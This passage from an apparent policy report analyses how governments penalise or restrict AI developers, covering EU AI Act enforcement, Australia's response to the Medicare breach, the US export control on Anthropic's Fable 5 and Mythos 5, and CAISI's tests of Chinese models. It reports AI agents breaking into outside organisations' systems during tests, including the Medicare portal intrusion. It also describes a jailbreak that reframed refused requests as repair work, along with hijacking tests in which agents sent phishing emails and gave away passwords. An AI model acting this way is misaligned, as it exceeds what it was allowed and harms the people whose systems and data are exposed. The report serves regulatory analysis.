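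The signal against Chinese models has not visibly reduced their overall use either. National Law Review puts their share of the text that OpenRouter processed in mid-2026 at roughly 61 percent, more than a year after the first device bans. But OpenRouter's users are mostly programmers and startups, and officials are more likely to influence banks, hospitals and defence contractors. A bank's lawyers may reject a Chinese model privately, and the usage figures don't measure how often that happens.

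## Fines and withdrawal from a market by a safety regulator

A safety regulator can fine a developer for what it has done and tell it to take a model off the whole market. The EU has both powers under its AI Act. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office handles most of this enforcement.

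The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, although the developer can argue otherwise. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents.

### From a request for information to a fine

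The European Commission says it prefers to begin with informal talks and may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. The mildest of these powers is a request for information, which the developer must answer. According to the official text on the Commission's *Article 91* page, the request must state its purpose, legal basis and deadline, and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

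The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can next ask the developer to meet its basic duties (such as keeping technical documentation), to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A request for withdrawal just has to be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably want strong evidence for such a drastic step. If the developer offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

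The Commission can fine a developer that refuses one of these measures, even though they are called requests. Article 101, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)*, allows fines for intentional or negligent breaches of the Act, for missing or misleading answers, and for refusing a measure or access to the model. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to developers with turnover below €500 million. For Z.ai, which had $105 million of revenue in 2025, the maximum would be at least 14 percent of that revenue if a euro is worth a dollar or more.

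Before fining a developer, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For other measures, Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* applies the safeguards of a 2019 regulation on product inspections. The Commission must tell the developer the exact grounds for a measure and how to challenge it, and must normally give it at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

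### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models once they are on the market.

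OpenAI and Anthropic both received requests after their models broke into other organisations' computers during tests. An OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had briefed the Commission before these incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

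Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 55, however, requires developers of systemic-risk models to deal with risks from development as well as from sale and use. The exemption looks weakest where the model was already on sale in Europe, or where a test reached real computers outside the laboratory.

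By November the Commission had asked both companies for more information about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to back every further step, up to fines and removal from the market. The Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a request for measures or a fine by early December.

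The EU AI Office may not have enough staff to act much faster. In a report cited by Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the campaign group Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### When a fine or a withdrawal is credible

If the EU accounts for 25 percent of the invented developer's $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would cost the developer more than losing the EU market for a month, but much less than losing it for a year. In the table, serving customers is again assumed to cost 40 percent of what they pay.

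| Penalty | Revenue lost or fine paid | Cost after savings on computing |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine of 3% | $600 million | $600 million |
| EU market closed for one month | $417 million | $250 million |
| EU market closed for one year | $5 billion | $3 billion |

A withdrawal would cost the developer as much revenue as the maximum fine after about six weeks, or after about ten weeks if savings on computing are subtracted from the lost revenue.

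However, the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The fine was roughly a quarter of 1 percent of Google's parent company's yearly revenue, while the law allows up to 10 percent. A fine at the same fraction of the AI Act's maximum would cost the invented developer only about $15 million. In September, Google changed how it displays search results, so the threat of further fines may matter more than the first one.

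The threat of a fine is most credible when the breach is easy to document, such as an unanswered request or a missing incident report. A fine lets European customers keep their service, and the Commission has decades of experience fining large companies under competition law. But a fine takes time and leaves a dangerous model running. It is also hard to collect from a company with no assets in the EU, particularly one that denies European law applies to it, as DeepSeek did in Italy.

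Withdrawing an AI system from the market can protect people quickly, but it also takes the system away from every European business that relies on it. The threat of withdrawal is therefore most credible when an evaluation has found a serious and continuing danger, the developer won't fix it, and customers can switch to a rival. It is least credible for a past incident that harmed few people.

The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses to withdraw a model. If the hypothetical developer's leading model brings in a third of its revenue, withdrawing it from the EU for a month costs about $139 million. Complying has the lower expected cost if the developer sees more than a 23 percent chance that refusal would bring the full $600 million fine. If it expects a fine of $15 million, refusing would save it money even if the fine were certain, unless refusal risked further fines or losses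 elsewhere.

### Whether European rules spread

A company sometimes applies a large market's rules to its products everywhere because that is cheaper than making two versions. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. For instance, Apple switched the iPhone to the USB-C charging port worldwide in 2023, after the EU passed a law requiring that port on phones sold there from the end of 2024.

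Bradford gives five conditions for the effect. The market must be large, and its regulators must be able to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere and apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to local consumers. The company must also find it impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to make a separate version for that market.

The EU meets the condition on size, but AI developers can often make a separate version for Europe. Suppose applying an EU rule everywhere would cost the invented developer $200 million a year, and making a separate European version would cost $50 million. It would make the separate version. If that version cost $300 million instead, it would apply the rule everywhere. It would leave Europe only if both options cost more than the $3 billion a year it earns there after computing costs. Several developers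 have postponed the choice by launching elsewhere first.

| Product | What the company did | Main legal concern | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Left the EU out of a wide expansion in May 2023 | Privacy | Opened there in July 2023 with more explanation and user controls |
| Meta AI assistant | Postponed its European launch in June 2024 | Privacy, especially training on users' posts | Opened there in March 2025, at first with text features only |
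| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Left out the EU when it launched in the United States in October 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Arrived there in spring 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | Denied a licence to people and companies based in the EU in September 2024 | Regulation that Meta called unpredictable | Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025 |

These cases are mostly evidence against a worldwide effect. Google, Meta and Apple eventually released their chatbots and phone features in Europe because the market was valuable, but they could adapt or delay the European version without changing the product elsewhere. Meta withheld the Llama models for longer, which cost it little direct revenue because it gives the models away. The companies' explanations also served their interests, since a delay puts pressure on European lawmakers to relax the rules.

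None of the four delays was over the AI Act's safety duties, which are harder to confine to one region. When a developer trains its model differently to remove a dangerous ability, or secures its laboratory against theft, the change usually applies to all its customers, whereas a filter on answers can apply in Europe alone. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for training and laboratory security than for filters, notices and privacy settings.

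There is some weak evidence that EU regulation changes how AI developers behave. The European Commission says that most developers of the most advanced models have signed its code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting their duties under the EU AI Act, and are applying it. Meta refused to sign. But several signatories had published their own safety policies before the code existed, so EU regulation doesn't explain all of their current practices.

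If a developer withholds an unsafe product from Europe, people there are safer from its bad advice, but the developer has less reason to fix it. Withholding the product also does not stop attacks by agents abroad. In June 2026, one such agent broke into an Australian government portal.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health statistics agency. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

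The agent got the portal's server to run its commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept its access.

OpenAI recorded the incident internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

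Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that the breach was one of at least four involving Australian government websites. OpenAI said the breach was unintentional.

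On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies. The regulator could penalise companies that breach mandatory safety and security duties, refuse independent checks of their models by Australia's AI Safety Institute or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

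The review also recommended that agencies consider changes to criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if its model engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The government has accepted the recommendation, which commits it to considering the offence but not yet to creating it.

### Why Australia did not punish OpenAI at once

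Australia had no clear legal basis for punishing OpenAI. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says the agent broke no current law, but it does not attribute that conclusion to the review. The government has not released the full report. The federal police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law.

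Intent would probably be hard to prove. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. A prosecutor would have to attribute this intent and knowledge to OpenAI, which says it learned of the breach almost two months later. The proposed offence would avoid this problem because it depends on what the company did to prevent the harm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, pointed out that a human who did the same hacking would face prosecution.

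Australia also lacked a regulator with suitable powers. Its national AI plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards and gave the AI Safety Institute only an advisory role, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. In April 2026 the government still intended to build on existing laws, according to its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026).

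Blocking ChatGPT would have punished Australian users for the actions of an agent they had never used, and it would not have stopped the next such agent. Albanese also described the direct consequences as minor, which would have made a severe response hard to defend.

The Australian government had some leverage over OpenAI through data centres. OpenAI was working with the Australian company NextDC on a 612-megawatt centre in Sydney that still needed state approval. Refusing approval would have hurt OpenAI, but it would also have deprived Australia of investment and punished NextDC, which had nothing to do with the breach. Australian technology laws had already strained relations with Washington, but Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, thought the government was willing to risk further strain.

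A new law is slower, but it applies to every developer and can require the early warning that Australia did not get. Head Topics reports that companies should receive some protection from penalties if they report incidents on time. This is sensible because OpenAI found this breach by reviewing its own records, and a developer that expects punishment for every disclosure has less reason to look for breaches. The penalty for concealing an incident would have to be much larger than the penalty for an incident the company reports promptly.

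The plan's effect will depend on details that the government has not settled, including the size of the penalties and the deadline for reporting. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models. In early December the government still expected to introduce the legislation in 2027 and had not penalised OpenAI.

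## When the developer's own government cuts off access

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing an export control on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. By about ten that night, Anthropic had shut off both models for customers worldwide. The American government could do this without a new law, which Australia had needed before it could penalise OpenAI. The United States had used export controls on the chips that train AI models, but never before on access to a model.

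### How using a chatbot could count as an export

American export rules cover information as well as goods. A company that emails a controlled chip design to Berlin has exported it. Showing the design to a German engineer in the company's California office also counts as an export to Germany, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreigners for this purpose.

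The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any destination or any foreign person, including by deemed export, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026).

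Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence services might obtain. That rule concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for an order that also covered users in Britain and Canada.

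Sending a copy of a model's weights abroad would probably be an export, but people who use a hosted model receive only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model's technology is a considerable stretch, because BIS decided in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release. BIS also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely was not an export, provided they received no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none.

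The government has two possible replies. One is that foreign developers can distil a model from its answers, so access may eventually transfer some of its capabilities. The Harvard Law Review essay gives a reason to doubt this argument: the rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it. The other reply is that a dangerous answer, such as working attack code, may itself be controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the order had an at least facially plausible legal framework, unlike the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. But he points out that the theory about dangerous answers justifies blocking all access only if the model's filters don't work.

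Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on the question.

### From the release to the shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests resembling hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it for defensive security work.

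Anthropic released both on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. Fortune (2026) reports that they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

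Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it would not describe. The Decoder reports that the 90 minutes began only when the government's letter arrived at about 5:20 p.m. The letter gave no reasons either. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the next day that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. If the company had only 90 minutes, it could not have built and tested a repair, so withdrawal was the only way to comply.

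### How serious the bypass was

Sacks said that the jailbreak made it possible to operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety. A day earlier, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) had described the technique as narrow and the vulnerabilities it exposed as few, minor and previously known. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a flaw like this, no leading developer could release anything.

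Anthropic later tested the claim that Fable had given users something new. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the vulnerabilities described in Amazon's report. Amazon's report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same one. These models included Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7.

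Those are the company's own tests, but an outside expert reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers worked with known or deliberately planted flaws. After Fable refused a request, they reworded it as routine repair work and then needed several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defence and warns that Anthropic could not block it without making the model worse at fixing software.

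Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter against the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris says she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report when she wrote, and that her colleagues had signed the letter without seeing the report. Their letter is therefore good evidence that defenders valued these models and that rival models had similar abilities, but it offers little evidence about Amazon's finding.

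The public evidence favours Anthropic's narrow claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But the government may have known more than it disclosed. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* mentions reports that a Chinese group had gained access to the model. Such access would explain an export control better than Amazon's finding does.

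According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it's hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide licence requirement.

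### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the shutdown. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he credited "significant progress" in the talks and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

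By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases and passed the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, report significant jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for joint research. Some of this was not new, as Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and both American officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. But according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its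 promises.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. It would be useful because the government and Anthropic had no agreed threshold for withdrawing a model. But Anthropic has an interest in the result, because its own tests suggest that Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure.

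### Safety, pressure or retaliation

The government's actions closely fit the definition of economic coercion. Officials made a demand, imposed a loss when Anthropic refused, and removed the loss after the company repaired the model and made further commitments. The pressure also succeeded more clearly than any of the service blocks against Grok. Anthropic might have addressed Amazon's finding anyway, but it considered the finding minor, so it probably would not have accepted so many extra false alarms without the order.

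It is unclear whether the government used coercion mainly to protect the public. Several companies had raised concerns, and officials told Politico that export controls were a last resort. But the order did not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or other models that could do the same things. It also left Americans legally free to use Fable, although an American criminal could have used the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. The order may have left Americans out because export law generally applies only to foreigners, but that doesn't explain why the government left the other models alone.

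Some critics suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over permitted uses. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to expel the company. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export controls, said the administration had made no secret of its hostility to Anthropic. The administration also tried to discredit Moussouris by calling her a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she had read the report correctly.

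Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection. Later events give his denial some support. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure, although it received a binding order rather than a request. The government also lifted that order within three weeks, whereas the Pentagon's designation was still in force in November. Officials who mainly wanted revenge would probably have kept the order in place longer. Officials' dislike of Anthropic may still have made them less patient with it, but the public evidence can't show how much.

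The government's procedure made all these motives harder to assess. Four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether the dangerous ability was unique to Anthropic's models, what evidence he had and what would end the restriction. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks whether the department had met the legal requirements for interagency review and public notice. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with clear procedures and technical standards.

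Other developers now have a reason to cooperate even without such a law. An executive order of 2 June invites them to show powerful models to the government up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no licensing requirement. In July, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't do so. The law firm HSF Kramer has reasonably questioned how voluntary the review is.

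### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality while people were using them. A network address shows roughly where a user is, and a payment card shows where it was issued. Neither shows whether a student in Boston is French or American. A company account may also serve hundreds of employees of different nationalities. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic shut out all its customers to avoid violating it.

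| Period in 2026 | Legal position | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | No licence requirement | Fable for the public; Mythos for selected partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Licence needed for any foreigner | Neither model |
| 26 to 30 June | Approved organisations exempt for Mythos only | Mythos for those organisations, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | No licence requirement | Fable for the public; Mythos for approved American organisations, with talks about other partners |

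On 30 June, Anthropic was still consulting the government about which other partners should get Mythos, although the licence requirement had ended. The government therefore kept some influence over access.

A future order might cut off only foreign users. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Those records could let a developer comply while still serving its American customers. Such an order would do less economic damage to the United States and would probably be easier to impose, but foreign users would still lose access.

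No importing state could have achieved the worldwide shutdown. Such a state can block its residents' access to a server or threaten the developer's local sales, but the server remains available to everyone else, including residents who use a VPN. The home state can order the developer to disable access at the server itself. A VPN can't get around that, because it only changes where the user appears to be.

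The home state can also threaten much more revenue than a country with a small share of sales. Suppose the invented developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue earns a third of it from its leading model. An 18-day worldwide shutdown of that model would put about $329 million at risk. If a country with 2 percent of sales blocked all the developer's products for the same period, about $20 million would be at risk. The actual loss from the shutdown would be smaller if customers moved to the developer's other models, as Anthropic's could.

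This power has limits, since an American order can't switch off a Chinese company's server or recall weights that people have already downloaded. Cutting off access also hurts the home state's economy. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the American AI industry, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. A home state may also tolerate a model that harms people abroad but earns money at home, and the foreign victims can't make it act.

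### What the shutdown cost allies

Fable had been public for only three days, so probably few foreign organisations had come to depend on it. Legion said that losing access had significantly affected its business because it has Canadian teams. Security specialists in allied countries lost a tool for finding and fixing flaws. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament and former armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or testing the model when a foreign government switched it off.

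The French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports this warning and also covers new European technology plans. The Commission had proposed those plans before the order, but the shutdown strengthened the case for them.

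G7 leaders met in France a few days after the order. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Lutnick led meetings on the sidelines, and Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that allies called for global cooperation on safety standards. But the technical talks that ended the shutdown took place in Washington between Anthropic and American officials. The partial release of 26 June went to American organisations, and Anthropic's international partners for Mythos were still waiting for access when the controls ended.

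Competitors used the order to promote their own models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as having no export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. That is plausible for the advertising, but training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so Z.ai must have built GLM-5.2 before the order.

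### China's proposed limits

China's government also reportedly discussed limiting foreign access to its leading models in 2026, but by early December it had not imposed a comparable cutoff. Its October proposal covers exports of leading models' weights and would grant automatic licences for new open releases.

If China adopts this proposal, automatic approval of licences would leave foreign users about where they are now, while refusals could keep the largest new models inside China. Controlling weights alone would not stop foreigners from using a model on a Chinese server. China would also have to control remote access, as the United States did with Fable.

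China published its proposal for a whole class of models before putting it into force, so developers and foreign customers have had time to prepare, whereas Anthropic had only hours. But Z.ai, which offers customers a way around American controls, is still subject to Chinese ones, so its promise of borderless access now looks less secure for its future models than it did in June.

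## Public warnings about AI products

A public advisory leaves the product on sale, so the developer loses money only if other people decide to act on it. Suppose an agency warns that a coding assistant leaks passwords. A hospital can keep using the assistant, but if the hospital's passwords then leak through it, the technology chief will have to explain why she ignored an official warning. The hospital's insurer may raise the premium or refuse to cover such losses. Banks may charge the developer more for a loan because they expect it to lose customers. A procurement officer comparing the assistant with a similar product can easily justify choosing the competitor. A government with no testing laboratory of its own may repeat the warning or bar the product from official devices.

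A warning doesn't block the product, so the developer's whole loss falls under S in the earlier formula. If customers who bring in 3 percent of the hypothetical developer's $20 billion revenue leave for a year, it loses $600 million, the same as the EU's maximum fine. But this loss gives the developer a reason to fix the product only if a fix would bring the customers back. The agency therefore has to say what would lead it to withdraw the warning, then retest the product and announce the result.

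Buyers also have to trust the agency and know which product has which fault. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) and rated nine of them medium risk. But most of the safety test results it reports are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. An anonymous rating is little help to a company choosing between two of those models.

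Even a clear warning may fail if buyers have no alternative at a similar price. In 2012 the US House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, recalls that carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

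### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government came closest to issuing an official warning about an AI model on 30 September 2025, when CAISI, its AI testing centre, published an evaluation of DeepSeek. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies.

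The most useful result for companies that want to build agents concerned hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks that hide malicious instructions in emails, websites or other material an agent reads while it works. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow these instructions. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

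The announcement of the report went further than these specific findings. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one company can't support that claim about foreign AI in general. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use and echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but neither finding has much to do with hijacking. The South China Morning Post labelled its article *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) "Tech war", and a foreign buyer could easily have seen the evaluation as part of one too.

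CAISI has since published at least four more evaluations of Chinese models.

| Model and date of publication | American comparison | Capability | Security and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | Far easier to hijack and jailbreak |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | Censorship tests only |
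| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind | No tests reported |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Several, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | Similar to GPT-5.2 | Mixed |
| Kimi K3, July 2026, with Britain's AISI | Leading models for hacking | Behind at hacking, the only ability tested | Did not stop the model from attempting attacks |

In 2025, CAISI found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, however, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that passed CAISI's filter for similar ability and price, and the comparison counted only tasks that both models solved.

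The estimate that V4 Pro trailed by eight months also depends on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American ones released about two months earlier. On graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91 percent. On CAISI's hacking puzzles, V4 Pro scored 32 percent, which CAISI estimated from a subset of the puzzles, and Opus 4.6 scored 46 percent. CAISI's estimate is more reliable than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept some private, so developers could not easily have trained their models on the answers. Eight months is still an average over quite different abilities.

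CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable to a Chinese developer. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model, and it refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious. But it never refused to develop working attacks on browser software when the task did not state a malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. An agency's warnings about a rival country's products are more credible if it sometimes reports favourable findings about them too.

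This assessment also has a weakness that CAISI acknowledges. CAISI tested the American models through cloud services with the developers' extra safety filters on, but ran GLM-5.2's downloaded weights on its own servers. Z.ai's hosted service might have done better or worse, so the comparison is fair for a company that plans to download the weights but less fair for someone who uses the app.

DeepSeek had little reason to think that fixing its models would restore its reputation. The 2025 announcement set no standard for the company to meet, and the V4 Pro evaluation reported no hijacking tests, so buyers could not learn from it whether the main fault, vulnerability to hijacking, remained.

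### What buyers did

There is little sign that the 2025 evaluation reduced the use of Chinese models. CAISI reported that DeepSeek downloads had risen nearly 1,000 percent, but that rise came before the warning. By January 2026, DeepSeek's share of open-model use on OpenRouter had fallen, while the share held by Xiaomi, another Chinese developer, had grown. Buyers following Lutnick's advice about foreign AI would not have switched to another Chinese developer.

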